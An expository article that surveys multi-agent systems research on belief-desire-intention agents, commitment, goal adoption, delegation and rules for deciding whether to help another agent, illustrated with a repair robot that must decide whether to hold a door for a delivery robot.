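# How artificial agents adopt each other's goals, anticipate reactions and form intentions

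## Goals, plans and intentions in artificial agents

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions based on the information it has about its surroundings. When several agents share the same surroundings, one may take another's goal into account when deciding what to do, which researchers call goal adoption. Whether this is worthwhile often depends on how the other agent will react, so theories of goal adoption also tend to cover how agents predict each other's reactions. These theories build on an older account of how a single agent gets from wanting something to intending it.

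Suppose a repair robot is carrying a spare part to a broken computer terminal on another floor, which it has to fix by noon. On its way to the lift, it passes a delivery robot that cannot get its trolley through a heavy door and asks it to hold the door open. Holding the door would take several minutes. Driving on seems quicker, but the delivery robot might then turn round and take the only lift. Here, the *helper* is the robot that has to decide whether to help, even if it decides not to, and the *partner* is the robot with the trolley.

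### Beliefs, desires and expected utility

*BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) starts from two kinds of data that such agents need. *Beliefs* are information about the likely state of the world, some of which may be false. *Desires* are the agent's objectives, or the payoffs that go with them, and an agent may have several that cannot all be achieved together. Both terms come from psychology, but here they name parts of a program. A belief, for example, can be a variable, a database or a set of logical expressions.

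Roughly, a *goal* is a state of the world that an agent may try to bring about, and a *plan* is a set of steps, possibly with gaps, for getting there. *Intentions in the Light of Goals* (Castelfranchi, 2014) treats desire as only one kind of goal and denies that every intention must start from a desire. *Decision Theoretic Planning and the Bounded Rationality of BDI Agents* (Boella, 2002) separates desires from goals more sharply. In this model, the agent's desires are a utility function and its goals are the inputs to its planner, some of which come from norms or from the wishes of other agents. This distinction is more useful for describing the robots at the door. The helper's planner can take in the partner's goal of getting the trolley through even if the helper has no desire to achieve it, and the helper may drop that goal during planning.

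A *utility function* $U$ gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Since a plan can turn out in more than one way, the agent compares plans by *expected utility*, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability, and picks the plan with the highest total:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_{s}P(s\mid\pi)\,U(s)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of plans under consideration and $P(s\mid\pi)$ is the probability of ending in state $s$ after carrying out plan $\pi$. Suppose a repair by noon has a utility of 10 for the helper and a late one has a utility of 0. If the helper drives straight on, it has a 90% chance of being in time, and if it stops for the door, it has a 70% chance. The expected utilities are 9 and 7, so it drives on. This calculation does not yet include the partner's reaction.

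Real planners cannot list and score every plan. The one that Boella uses starts with a few abstract plans, such as "get to the terminal somehow", and gives each an interval of expected utility, from the worst to the best that its detailed versions could yield. It then replaces abstract steps with more specific ones, which narrows the intervals. If the upper end of one plan's interval is below the lower end of another's, the planner drops the poorer plan without examining its variants. But planning takes time, which lowers the value of every plan. A supervising module therefore stops the search when another round of refinement would leave the agent no better off. The agent then chooses the plan with the highest value of $\alpha u+(1-\alpha)l$, where $u$ and $l$ are the upper and lower ends of the plan's interval and $\alpha$ is the weight the agent gives to the upper end. This plan becomes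 the agent's intention, though it may be incomplete and may not be the best one available.

### What an intention adds to a preference

Even a strong preference for driving on does not commit the agent to doing so. The formula keeps no record of earlier results, so running it again ten seconds later with slightly different probabilities may give a different answer. Rao and Georgeff point out that decision theory requires the agent to recompute its choice whenever the world changes, and that the world changes again during the computation. An ordinary computer program, once started, runs to the end even if the reason for running it has gone. Neither approach works for an agent whose surroundings change about as fast as it can compute. Rao and Georgeff therefore add a third store next to beliefs and desires, the *intention*, which holds the course of action that the agent has currently chosen.

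The philosopher Michael Bratman had reached a similar idea from the human side in a book of 1987, and Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned it into a design for machines. (Their example is also a repair robot, Rosie, though Rosie never meets a trolley.)

In this design, an intention first makes the agent look for means to carry it out. Once the helper intends to be at the terminal by noon, it has to work out which route to take and which part to bring. Its plan can start out incomplete, leaving parts of the day open or fixing the end and leaving the means for later, as when someone decides to buy a book before thinking about how to pay. But the agent has to fill in the details in time. If at five to twelve it still has no way of reaching the terminal, its plan has what Bratman and colleagues call means-end incoherence.

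An intention also closes off options. Before the agent deliberates, a quick test called the compatibility filter removes options that conflict with its existing plans. The test has to be quick because a filter that took as long as deliberation would save no time. Bratman and colleagues suggest one version that only checks whether two actions overlap in time and place. Quick tests make mistakes. A "leaky" filter lets through options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks options that don't. How much the filter removes also depends on how detailed the plan is. Spending all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy a book by any means. Similarly, a plan to reach the terminal by noon may leave time to hold a door when a plan to take the lift at 11.40 does not.

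Agents also need to resist reconsidering their plans. An agent that reopened its plans at every surprise would get little benefit from having them, so it normally ignores options that are incompatible with them. The exception is an option that triggers the *filter override*, a set of conditions that the designer considers serious enough to reopen the question. Suppose Rosie arrives to replace a picture tube and finds that somebody has merely turned the contrast down. Rosie should clearly reconsider, since turning a knob is far easier than replacing the tube. On another visit, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable, deliberates, and ends up with a plan that is slightly better, but not by enough to justify the time spent finding it. Bratman and colleagues think a designer could not tune the override so that only the first sort of case happens. They add that the idea is odd in itself, because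 an agent that deliberated only when doing so would lead to a worthwhile change might as well switch without deliberating.

Bratman holds that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires, because even an agent's strongest desire does not settle what it will do. Boella disagrees that commitment needs a separate kind of mental state. In his model, the agent keeps to its plan because the effort of looking for another would probably outweigh the benefit. This explains well enough why a busy agent does not keep changing its mind. The explanation seems weaker when computing takes little effort, since it implies that a fast agent with time to spare would have hardly any commitments.

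### Persistent goals, and goals that depend on a reason

The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), studied commitment by asking when an agent may give up a goal. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal $p$ if it believes that $p$ is not yet true, has chosen that $p$ come true later, and will not abandon this choice, even for a better option, until it believes either that $p$ has come true or that $p$ never can.

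For a helper this is too strict. Suppose that it has committed itself to getting the trolley through the door, and the partner then decides to leave the trolley where it is. The trolley is not through yet and getting it through is still possible, so the helper has to carry on. Cohen and Levesque also have a version of the persistent goal that is relative to a reason $q$, and this version adds one more exit: the agent may drop the goal once it believes that $q$ is false. In a notation close to the one that Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, use for the plain version, the relative goal of an agent $x$ is:

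$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{PGOAL}(x,p,q)\equiv\;&\text{BEL}(x,\neg p)\,\wedge\,\text{CHOOSE}(x,\text{LATER}\;p)\;\wedge\\
&\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\neg q),\;\neg\text{CHOOSE}(x,\text{LATER}\;p)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

BEL marks what the agent believes and CHOOSE marks what it has chosen. The symbol $\neg$ means "not", $\vee$ means "or", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\Box$ means "always". BEFORE$(A,B)$ means that $B$ cannot happen until $A$ has. Removing $\text{BEL}(x,\neg q)$ leaves the plain persistent goal. If $q$ is "the partner wants the trolley through the door", the helper is free to leave as soon as it learns that the partner has changed its mind.

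Cohen and Levesque define an intention as a persistent goal to have *done* something, having believed beforehand that one was about to do it. The belief requirement rules out accidents. They define intending an action and intending a result separately. For Castelfranchi, every intention includes both, as two layers that can fail independently. For example, a helper that intends to hold a door so a trolley can pass may fail to hold it, or may hold it and the trolley may still jam.

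In 1992, the computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out faults in the 1990 definitions, which Creel and colleagues try to repair. One theorem implies that, under fairly mild conditions, an agent's persistent goal comes true whether or not the agent acts on it. Another result is that an agent cannot intentionally perform the same action twice in a row because, having just done it, the agent cannot believe that it has not. An agent also cannot act on two intentions at once, such as making a repair and holding a door, without knowing beforehand how their steps will interleave.

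Creel and colleagues deal with the luck by assuming that agents do not put things off forever. They deal with the repeated action by tying each action to an expected outcome, so a second ring of an alarm can be meant for people who were out of earshot of the first. For the two tasks, they introduce a weaker, future-directed intention, in which the agent commits to bringing something about before it has the whole plan. Only the intention to act now requires the full sequence. This account fits the helper much better.

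### The belief-desire-intention loop

The belief-desire-intention architecture, or BDI, puts these parts into a program that runs in a cycle. In the version of Rao and Georgeff each pass goes like this:

1. The agent reads the queue of new events and generates options from them.
2. It deliberates and selects some of the options.
3. It adds these to its intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an elementary action now, it carries out the action.
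5. It takes in whatever has happened outside in the meantime.
6. It drops the desires and intentions that have succeeded, and then those that have become impossible.

The partner's request enters as an event in step 1. Step 6 includes the two conditions for dropping a plain persistent goal, but a designer has to add the condition that the agent drops a goal when the reason for it no longer holds. Rao and Georgeff leave the degree of commitment open. A blindly committed agent refuses any change of belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments, a single-minded agent lets new beliefs override them, and an open-minded agent lets new desires override them as well.

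The loop cannot run as written because the logical reasoning it requires is not computable, so working systems simplify it. The Procedural Reasoning System, one of the first BDI programs, stored only plain facts about the present and used a library of ready-made plans, each with a triggering event, a precondition and a body of steps. Its successor, dMARS, worked the same way.

A larger example was OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport when Rao and Georgeff wrote about it. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at a time, one for each arriving aircraft and several with general duties. The agent in charge of the landing order kept to its sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed the next one could land at its assigned time. A shift in the wind did not by itself make the agent recalculate the sequence, although strict decision theory would have required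 it to do so every time.

### Why other agents are a special case

Bratman and colleagues remark that no environment really contains only one agent, since natural events affect what happens even where there is no other person or robot. This is true, but it puts the weather and the delivery robot in the same class. Rao and Georgeff do much the same when they draw the agent's future as a tree with two kinds of branching point, one where the agent chooses and one where the uncertain environment determines what happens. They list the presence of other aircraft next to the wind among the things that may change unpredictably. This treatment is fine for the wind, which will blow the same way whatever landing order the system picks.

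Unlike the wind, the partner reacts to the helper. Whether it heads for the lift depends on whether the helper holds the door. The tree can represent this with different probabilities after each of the helper's choices, and the expected-utility formula already allows for it, since $P(s\mid\pi)$ depends on the plan. The helper can estimate the probabilities for the wind from past records. For the partner, it needs a *partner model*, an account of what the partner believes, wants and can do, from which it works out what the partner would do next in each case. The partner may be modelling the helper in the same way.

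A helper with a partner model can bring the partner's reaction into the decision itself, in four steps:

1. The helper adds the partner's goal to its own set of goals. This is only *weak adoption*: the goal is up for consideration, and the helper has no commitment to achieving it.
2. It builds plans that serve the partner's goal along with its own, and plans that leave the partner's goal out.
3. For each plan, it predicts how the partner would react.
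4. It compares the plans by the utility of the state that would hold after the reaction, and chooses the best.

Step 3 changes the answer at the door. Suppose the helper expects that the partner, after a refusal, will take the lift, and that waiting for the lift to come back would cut the chance of a timely repair from 90% to 50%. Driving on is then worth 5 instead of 9, while holding the door is still worth 7. The helper now stops because of this prediction, although it cares no more about the trolley than before. If the helper thinks the partner will take the lift after a refusal with probability $r$, driving on is worth $9-4r$, and holding the door is better only if $r$ is more than one half.

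## What adopting another agent's goal means

The repair robot adopted the delivery robot's goal in the first of its four steps, before it planned anything. During the 1990s, Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues in Rome worked out what adopting another agent's goal involves and why an agent with its own goals would do it.

### From a shared world to social action

Castelfranchi (1997), in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, builds his account of social behaviour from single agents that act in the same world. These agents *interfere* with each other, meaning that what one does makes another's goals easier or harder to reach, whether or not they communicate. For example, someone can delay a repair robot by leaving a trolley in front of the lift, or speed it up by propping a door open.

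Sometimes an agent cannot reach its goal at all without another agent. Miceli and Cesta (1993), in *Strategic Social Planning*, give a formal definition of this *dependence*. With $x$ for the helper and $y$ for the partner, it is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{S-DEP}(y,x,a,p)\equiv\;&\text{GOAL}(y,p)\wedge\neg\text{CANDO}(y,a)\wedge\text{CANDO}(x,a)\;\wedge\\
&\big(\text{DONE-BY}(x,a)\rightarrow\text{EVENTUALLY}\;p\big)
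\end{aligned}
$$

In words, the partner has the goal $p$ but cannot perform the action $a$. The helper can perform $a$, and doing so will bring about $p$. The delivery robot depends on the repair robot in this sense because it cannot push the trolley and hold the door at the same time.

Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, points out that an agent may not know that it depends on another agent, or may wrongly believe that it does. Dependence also does not always pass along a chain. If the repair robot depends on a mechanic for a new wheel, the delivery robot depends on the mechanic too only if the repair robot needs the wheel to hold the door.

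In *weak social action*, an agent acts on its beliefs about another agent's mind. The repair robot does this if it expects the delivery robot to head for the lift and hurries to get there first. In *strong social action*, the agent also has goals about what the other agent thinks or does. The repair robot may want the delivery robot to stay away from the lift, or to succeed with its trolley.

On this theory, delegation and adoption are the basic ingredients of exchange, cooperation and organisation. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) defines delegation as a case where an agent needs or would like another agent's action and includes it in its own plan. In adoption, an agent has a goal because, and for as long as, another agent has it. The delivery robot delegates holding the door, and the repair robot may adopt the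 goal of getting the trolley through.

Delegation can happen without adoption. In *weak delegation*, the partner relies on something the helper was going to do anyway. Suppose the delivery robot sees the repair robot heading for the same door. It believes the repair robot can open the door and will do so in time, and it prefers this to struggling with the handle itself, so it waits. It leaves the handle alone only as long as it plans to rely on the repair robot. If the repair robot turns off down a corridor, the delivery robot must reconsider. The repair robot has not adopted the delivery robot's goal and may not know that the delivery robot is waiting.

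A helper can adopt a partner's goal without delegation, acting unasked or even against the partner's wishes. *Strict delegation* combines delegation and adoption in an agreement, where the helper knows that the partner is relying on it and accepts the task.

### Doing something for the partner

Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, defines adoption by means of a relative goal, which, like Cohen and Levesque's relative persistent goal, depends on a reason:

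$$\text{ADOPT}(x,y,p)\equiv\text{R-GOAL}\big(x,\;p,\;\text{BEL}(x,\text{GOAL}(y,p))\big)$$

A helper adopts its partner's goal $p$ when it has the goal $p$ because it believes that the partner has it. This rules out goals that two agents merely happen to share. If the repair robot wants the door open because it is also going through, it has the same goal as the delivery robot but has not adopted it, since it would want the door open even if the delivery robot did not.

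The formula does let in imitation, as Castelfranchi notes. Suppose the repair robot sees the delivery robot going off to charge and decides that it would like a charge as well. It has acquired a goal because the other robot has one, but it is not doing anything for the other robot. Castelfranchi therefore suggests a better version, in which the helper's goal is for the partner to obtain $p$:

$$\text{ADOPT}(x,y,p)\equiv\text{R-GOAL}\big(x,\;\text{OBTAIN}(y,p),\;\text{BEL}(x,\text{GOAL}(y,p))\big)$$

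The partner obtains $p$ only if $p$ is true and the partner believes that it is. So if a helper opens a door after the delivery robot has left to look for another route, the helper must still let the robot know that the door is open.

Accidental help does not count as goal adoption under either version. Castelfranchi gives the example of a bus passenger who thinks she has a right to someone else's seat. If the other passenger gets up because the bus has reached his stop, she gets the seat, but he has not adopted her goal.

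The trolley may get through the door in all of these cases, but the differences between them affect what the robot does when something changes. If the trolley gets stuck halfway, a robot that opened the door for its own use will drive on, while one that adopted the partner's goal will stay.

### Considering a goal and committing to it

In Castelfranchi's definition, the helper comes to have the partner's goal "and possibly pursue" it. So a helper can stop at weak adoption, where the partner's goal is one more option to consider, or go on to strong adoption, where it commits to achieving the goal. (This sense of "weak" is unrelated to the one in weak delegation or weak social action.) Castelfranchi separates the two stages when he describes how an agent deals with a norm. The agent first accepts the norm and forms a goal from it, then decides whether to comply. Falcone and Castelfranchi's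 strict adoption is always strong because it includes the intention to achieve the task.

Using "adopt" for both senses makes authors appear to disagree. Suppose the repair robot considers holding the door, decides that driving on is better, and drives on. It adopted the delivery robot's goal in the weak sense but not in the strong sense. One author could say that a cooperative agent adopts every reasonable request, and another that an agent adopts a goal only when doing so benefits it, and both could be describing this robot.

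People who write agent programs use "adopt" more broadly. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) describes how agents adopt, pursue and drop goals in general. In this usage, a robot can also adopt the goal of charging its own battery, with no other agent involved.

Weak adoption is useful because the helper often cannot tell what a request will require of it until it has tried to plan for it. An agent capable only of strong adoption would have to accept or refuse the request before knowing this.

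### Reasons for adopting a goal

Miceli and Cesta use an office example to examine the reasons for helping. A research centre's e-mail server is down. John wants to send a message and cannot reset the server, but his colleague Carol can. If Carol is about to reset it because she needs e-mail herself, John only has to wait. This is exploitation, and Carol has not adopted John's goal.

Carol might instead reset the server for John's sake, expecting nothing in return. Castelfranchi calls this terminal or altruistic adoption and thinks it is rare.

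Carol might also reset the server in exchange for something. Suppose she needs a translation from ancient Greek, which John knows. She has to believe that she depends on John for the translation and that resetting the server is a way of getting it. Resetting a server does not normally lead to a translation, so John has to create the connection by promising to translate if she resets it. Their needs, and the effort of meeting them, also have to be roughly comparable. Castelfranchi cites Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker, who provide our dinner out of regard for their own interest. Such traders may not care whether the customer eats, but they have to understand what the customer wants and work to provide it.

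John could create the same connection with a threat. He could say that unless Carol resets the server, he will not do the translation or will do something else that gets in her way. She then adopts his goal to avoid a loss.

Suppose John and Carol have written a paper together and have to send it off tonight. Carol resets the server because John needs it for a goal that is also hers. She is arguably helping for personal advantage here too, but Castelfranchi distinguishes this from exchange because the temptation to cheat is different. In an exchange, it is rational for each side to try to get the other's help without giving anything back. But if Carol doesn't reset the server, her own paper doesn't go out either.

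Finally, Carol may reset the server because it is her job. Miceli and Cesta count this as benevolence towards a class of people rather than towards John personally. Castelfranchi adds that whoever issues a norm also wants people to follow it for the right reason. A general wants soldiers to obey an order because it comes from the right person, not because they like him or need the money. Fear of sanctions is a second-best reason.

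The reason for helping affects whether the person helped owes anything in return. If the passenger on the bus gives up his seat out of generosity, the woman is in his debt. If he gives it up because he accepts that she has a right to it, she owes him nothing, and he would have wronged her by staying put. The reason also affects when the helper can stop. If Carol resets the server as part of a trade, she can stop once she learns that John's Greek is not good enough, but if resetting it is her job, his Greek makes no difference.

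### Does an autonomous agent help only for its own ends?

In their 1995 book *Cognitive and Social Action*, Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi put all these reasons under one principle. An autonomous agent adopts another agent's goal only if it believes that doing so is a means to a goal it already has.

Dignum and Conte (1998), in *Intentional agents and goal formation*, treat this as a rule by which agents form new goals. In a simplified notation, the rule is:

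$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{GOAL}(x,g)\wedge\text{BEL}(x,\text{GOAL}(y,p))\wedge\text{BEL}\big(x,\text{INSTR}(\text{OBTAIN}(y,p),\,g)\big)\\
&\qquad\rightarrow\;\text{GOAL}(x,\text{OBTAIN}(y,p))
\end{aligned}
$$

INSTR$(a,b)$ means that $a$ is a means to $b$. If the helper has a goal $g$ and believes both that the partner has a goal $p$ and that the partner's obtaining $p$ would serve $g$, then it forms the goal that the partner obtain $p$. In the example of Carol and the translation, $g$ is having the Greek translated and $p$ is having the server running. The arrow makes these conditions sufficient for adopting a goal, while the principle makes them necessary. An agent satisfies both if it has no other way of acquiring goals from its partners.

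Miceli and Cesta define a benevolent agent by the same rule, but without the means. If the agent believes that its partner has the goal $p$, it will eventually have the goal $p$ too, whatever its other goals are. Castelfranchi would not call this adoption if a designer had written the goal into the agent, because the agent would have had no real choice.

Altruism looks like a counterexample to the principle. If Carol resets the server purely for John's sake, it is hard to see which of her own goals this serves. Castelfranchi himself defines altruistic adoption as adoption that is not a means to a higher personal advantage.

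He replies that "self-motivated" does not mean "selfish". He describes adoption as a chain of four goals. The helper has a motive, which may be selfish or may concern others. This motive leads it to want the partner to obtain $p$, so it wants $p$, and therefore intends some action. Carol's motive may be for John to do well, with resetting the server as a means to that. This goal is hers even though it is about him. She is an altruist because she does not want it as a means to some further benefit to herself.

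This reply saves the principle but makes it very easy to satisfy, because whatever Carol does for John, one can always credit her with a goal that it serves. The principle still distinguishes Carol from Miceli and Cesta's benevolent agent, which would form the goal of getting the server running as soon as it knew that John wanted this. If Carol cares about John's welfare and sees that he is about to send a furious message to the director, she may leave the server off. But to predict what a helper will do, one has to know its goals beforehand, and the principle does not supply them. Anyone applying it to Carol has to guess her goals, whereas a robot's designer can look up the robot's.

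The principle also fits strong adoption better than weak adoption. The repair robot first takes up the delivery robot's goal and predicts the reaction to each plan, and only then discovers that holding the door protects its access to the lift. If it had needed to believe this before considering the goal, it would have driven on. One could say that the robot weakly adopts the goal because considering requests usually benefits it, but this is a much looser sense of "means" than the one in the rule.

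### How much help to give

Once a helper has decided to help, it still has to settle what exactly to do. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish several levels of help by comparing what the helper does with what the partner delegated. (They mention sub-help only in passing.) Suppose the delivery robot asks the repair robot to hold the door while it pushes its trolley through on the way to a laboratory:

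| Level | What the helper does | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-help | Less than the partner asked | Leaves when the trolley is halfway through |
| Literal help | Exactly what the partner asked | Holds the door until the trolley is through |
| Overhelp | More, without changing the partner's plan | Holds the next door on the route as well |
| Critical help | Something different that achieves the same result | Wedges the door open |
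| Critical overhelp | Something different that also achieves more | Wedges both doors open |
| Hyper-critical help | Something that serves a goal or interest the partner overlooked | Sends the delivery robot to charge because its battery will not last to the laboratory |

A helper only has to understand a request to give literal help, but to give critical help it also needs to know the request's purpose. Castelfranchi gives the example of a child who brushes his teeth because his mother wants him to. She wants to prevent decay, but he doesn't know about decay and only wants to please her. If he lost his toothbrush, he would have no reason to think of rinsing his mouth instead. A helper that knows as little about its partner's purposes has the same difficulty finding an alternative.

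The way the partner delegates the task also limits what the helper can do. In *closed delegation*, the partner specifies the actions completely, as in "pull the handle and stand still for two minutes". In *open delegation*, it specifies only a result or an abstract task, as in "get my trolley through". Partners often have to leave a task open because they lack local knowledge. For instance, the delivery robot may not know that the door has a catch that keeps it open. But the more the helper decides for itself, the less likely the partner is to get exactly what it had in mind. When a partner delegates only part of a plan and leaves that part open, the two agents may carry out a plan that neither of them knows in full.

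Well-meant help can cause conflict. The delivery robot may object to the wedge because it has arranged for another robot to lock the door at noon, because it knows that wedges slip on this floor, or because it thinks a repair robot should not decide which doors stay open. Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most of these conflicts to be mild, because a partner that delegates a task normally expects some initiative from the helper. They consider serious conflicts more likely in organisations, where agents have different roles and only some are allowed to change a plan.

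Conte (1999), in *Artificial social intelligence*, expected personal software assistants to face the problem of protecting goals that the user never mentioned but that the task might damage. She doubted that an assistant could do this just by calculating the user's utility, since people change their preferences as they learn new things and often will not trade one goal for another. She also noticed that developers wanted assistants with more autonomy but dealt with the resulting problems by giving users more control. However, an assistant that consults its user at every step does not save the user much work.

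### Adoption through motivations

The Conte and Castelfranchi principle does not specify how a helper should choose among several goals when adopting any of them would serve one of its own ends. In *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, Luck and d'Inverno (1998) make comparing those goals part of adoption. Their model is written in Z, a mathematical language for specifying programs.

In this framework, an object is a thing with abilities. It becomes an agent when it has a goal, which somebody else can give it. A cup, for example, is an agent while it holds Anne's tea. An *autonomous* agent also has motivations, such as curiosity or hunger, and generates its own goals from them. Greed, for instance, can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank, but greed is not itself a goal because it does not describe a state of the world. Each motivation has a strength, which may be fixed or variable.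 The strength of hunger, for example, grows when the agent has not eaten and shrinks when it has.

A cup cannot choose which goals it is used for. If Anne is using it as a paperweight and Bill wants it for his tea, he can try to use it without moving it, persuade Anne to release it, or take it and risk an argument. Bill, however, is autonomous, so Anne has to persuade him before he will help her move a table. Luck and d'Inverno also imagine Anne incapacitating Bill and placing him by the door to keep out the draught. One could say that Bill then has the goal of keeping the draught out, but he has not adopted it and the two are not cooperating.

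For autonomous agents, adoption depends on a function $S$, which gives the motivational effect of satisfying a set of goals, in view of the agent's current motivations and the goals it already has. Let $B$ be the agent's stock of known goals. It adopts a set of goals $G$ only if no other set from this stock would have a greater effect:

$$\neg\exists H\subseteq B:\;H\neq G\;\wedge\;S(H)>S(G)$$

One of the alternatives is the empty set, so adopting $G$ must be at least as good as taking on no new goals. Similarly, an agent drops goals when dropping them is its most beneficial option. For example, if Anne destroys an arrangement that matters to Bill, he may stop helping her with the table.

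This condition describes strong adoption and is stricter than the Conte and Castelfranchi principle. The principle requires the partner's goal to serve one of the helper's goals, and strong adoption also requires it to do at least as well as every alternative the helper knows of.

Luck and d'Inverno say that they model the change in Bill's goals, not the persuasion that leads to it. Their earlier version, *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995), also leaves open how motivations change in response to the environment. The later paper allows the strength of motivations to vary but leaves the mechanism to whoever builds the agent. Because an agent can have only goals from its stock of known goals, it cannot adopt one that is entirely new to it.

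A more serious omission is that the condition leaves out the partner. Luck and d'Inverno describe adoption in words as taking up goals recognised in others, but their formal operation takes only an agent and a set of goals. Bill therefore satisfies the same condition whether he gets the goal of moving the table from Anne or comes up with it himself. If Anne no longer wants the table moved, Bill has no reason in the formal model to drop the goal. Castelfranchi's definition handles this better because the partner's goal is part of the reason for the helper's goal.

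The function $S$ also has no input for the partner's reaction. At the heavy door, the better choice depended on whether the delivery robot would take the lift. Luck and d'Inverno's condition gives the right answer if it is given a value of $S$ that accounts for the robot's reaction, but the model has no way to calculate that value.

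## Rules for deciding whether to help

Luck and d'Inverno left open how to calculate the value of helping. Several researchers have proposed ways to do so from what the helper gives up, what the partner gains and how the two have treated each other before. Their rules give different answers even for a very simple request. Suppose that holding the heavy door takes the repair robot 3 minutes and saves the delivery robot 5. A minute is worth the same to both robots, and for now the delivery robot will not take the lift if the repair robot refuses.

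### Three answers to one request

A purely self-interested helper considers only the 3 minutes it would lose, so it drives on. It would stop if it expected enough in return, such as a 50% chance of a later favour that saves it more than 6 minutes. But it has to know how likely the favour is, either from experience or, as in some later models, by simulating the partner.

A helper that gives both robots' minutes equal weight holds the door, because together they gain $5-3=2$ minutes. Other helpers count the partner's gain, but count it less than their own. If $c$ is the cost, $b$ is the partner's benefit and $w$ is the weight the helper gives to this benefit, the helper accepts when

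$$wb-c>0,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad w>\frac{c}{b}=\frac{3}{5}=0.6$$

A term like $wb$ is a *social preference* because it makes another agent's situation part of the helper's utility. It fits Conte and Castelfranchi's principle, since the partner's gain is one of the helper's ends. The formula does not specify how large $w$ should be.

### Fixed weights

Hogg and Jennings (2001), in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, compared several weights by experiment. They started from the economist John Harsanyi's social welfare function, which adds up everyone's utilities after multiplying each by a weight:

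$$W(a)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(a)$$

Here $u_i(a)$ is the utility of action $a$ for agent $i$. Hogg and Jennings split the sum into the helper's own utility and a social part for everyone else, and named five attitudes according to how the weight is divided between them. At the door, the attitudes give these answers:

| Attitude | Own weight | Social weight | Value of holding the door | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
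| Selfish | 1 | 0 | −3 | Refuse |
| Selfish tendency | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1 | Refuse |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Accept |
| Social tendency | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | Accept |
| Selfless | 0 | 1 | 5 | Accept |

The two weights add up to 1, so the answer changes when the social weight is 0.375. This is the same threshold as before, because 0.375 is 0.6 times the other weight, 0.625.

The experiments used Phoenix, a simulation in which six "firebosses" each protect one region of a park from fire. Each fireboss has one to three bulldozers and can ask the others for a loan. Lending a bulldozer leaves the lender less able to fight a fire of its own, and the fire spreads while a fireboss asks for help. Hogg and Jennings measured utility by the amount of land lost and averaged their results over 12 random runs with two to six fires each.

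When all six firebosses had the same attitude, the balanced ones lost the least land across the whole park. This is not very surprising, since the balanced rule aims at roughly the same total that the researchers measured. The selfless firebosses lost more land than the balanced ones because they never asked for help, even when a bulldozer was available. Firebosses with a social tendency also did badly for themselves when bulldozers were scarce. Hogg and Jennings explain that an extra bulldozer was so valuable that these agents kept asking for one, while their colleagues could not spare theirs.

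Adding selfish firebosses, which borrowed but never lent, hurt the selfless ones most. Balanced firebosses coped better because they kept a bulldozer when they could make good use of it. But adding a few selfish members to a selfless group reduced the total loss, because bulldozers then moved to where someone wanted them.

Hogg and Jennings then let each fireboss change its weights to suit the situation. A supervising layer chose whose utilities to include based on how many bulldozers the fireboss had and how dangerous the fire was. In an emergency, the fireboss could leave most of its colleagues out of the calculation and focus on the fire. Adjusting the weights this way improved individual results by almost 50% in some conditions. Letting firebosses learn which colleagues were likely to lend improved results further, though a single learner among selfish colleagues gained little. Trying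 out new colleagues too often was a mistake, because bulldozers from the far side of the park took a long time to arrive.

Hogg and Jennings acknowledge that the method relies on comparable utilities. Land lost in one region is easy to compare with land lost in another, but most agents have no such common measure. If the delivery robot reported its saving as 300 seconds and the repair robot took this for 300 minutes, the repair robot would agree to help under every attitude except the selfish one. A helper also has to estimate the other agents' utility functions from its dealings with them, and the calculation takes too long with hundreds or thousands of agents.

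### Keeping an account of past help

A fixed weight is the same for every partner, however much that partner has helped in the past. Sen (1996), in *Reciprocity*, instead proposed a rule by which self-interested agents decide whether to help a partner based on what that partner has done for them before.

The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates with a partner that cooperated last time. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed that it does well in simple games that two players repeat many times. Sen objects that these games are too regular, because both players give and benefit in the same round and the stakes never change. With real favours, one side usually does the work while the other benefits. In his example, A spends five minutes collecting B's photographs from a shop and then asks B for a lift to the airport, which will take B two hours. Under tit-for-tat,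 B has to agree, and has to keep agreeing if A asks for more lifts before B needs anything.

Reciprocity also needs a way to start. If every agent waits for its partner to help first, nobody ever helps. Sen's solution is to make the decision partly random:

$$P(\text{help})=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(\dfrac{c-\beta\bar{c}-B}{\tau}\right)}$$

Here $c$ is the extra cost of helping and $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of the helper's tasks. The balance $B$ is what the helper has saved thanks to this partner minus what it has spent helping that partner. The constant $\beta$ controls how generous the helper is to strangers, and $\tau$ controls how sharply its willingness falls as the cost rises.

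Sen used $\beta=0.5$ and $\tau=0.75$. If the repair robot's tasks cost 4 minutes on average, these settings give the following chances of holding the door:

| Balance with the delivery robot | Chance of helping |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes in the helper's favour | 94% |
| 1 minute in the helper's favour | 50% |
| 0 (they have never dealt with each other) | 21% |
| The helper is 3 minutes out of pocket | 0.5% |

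"In the helper's favour" means the helper has received more than it has given. A stranger has roughly a one in five chance of getting help. If the stranger gets help once and gives nothing back, it will almost certainly be refused next time.

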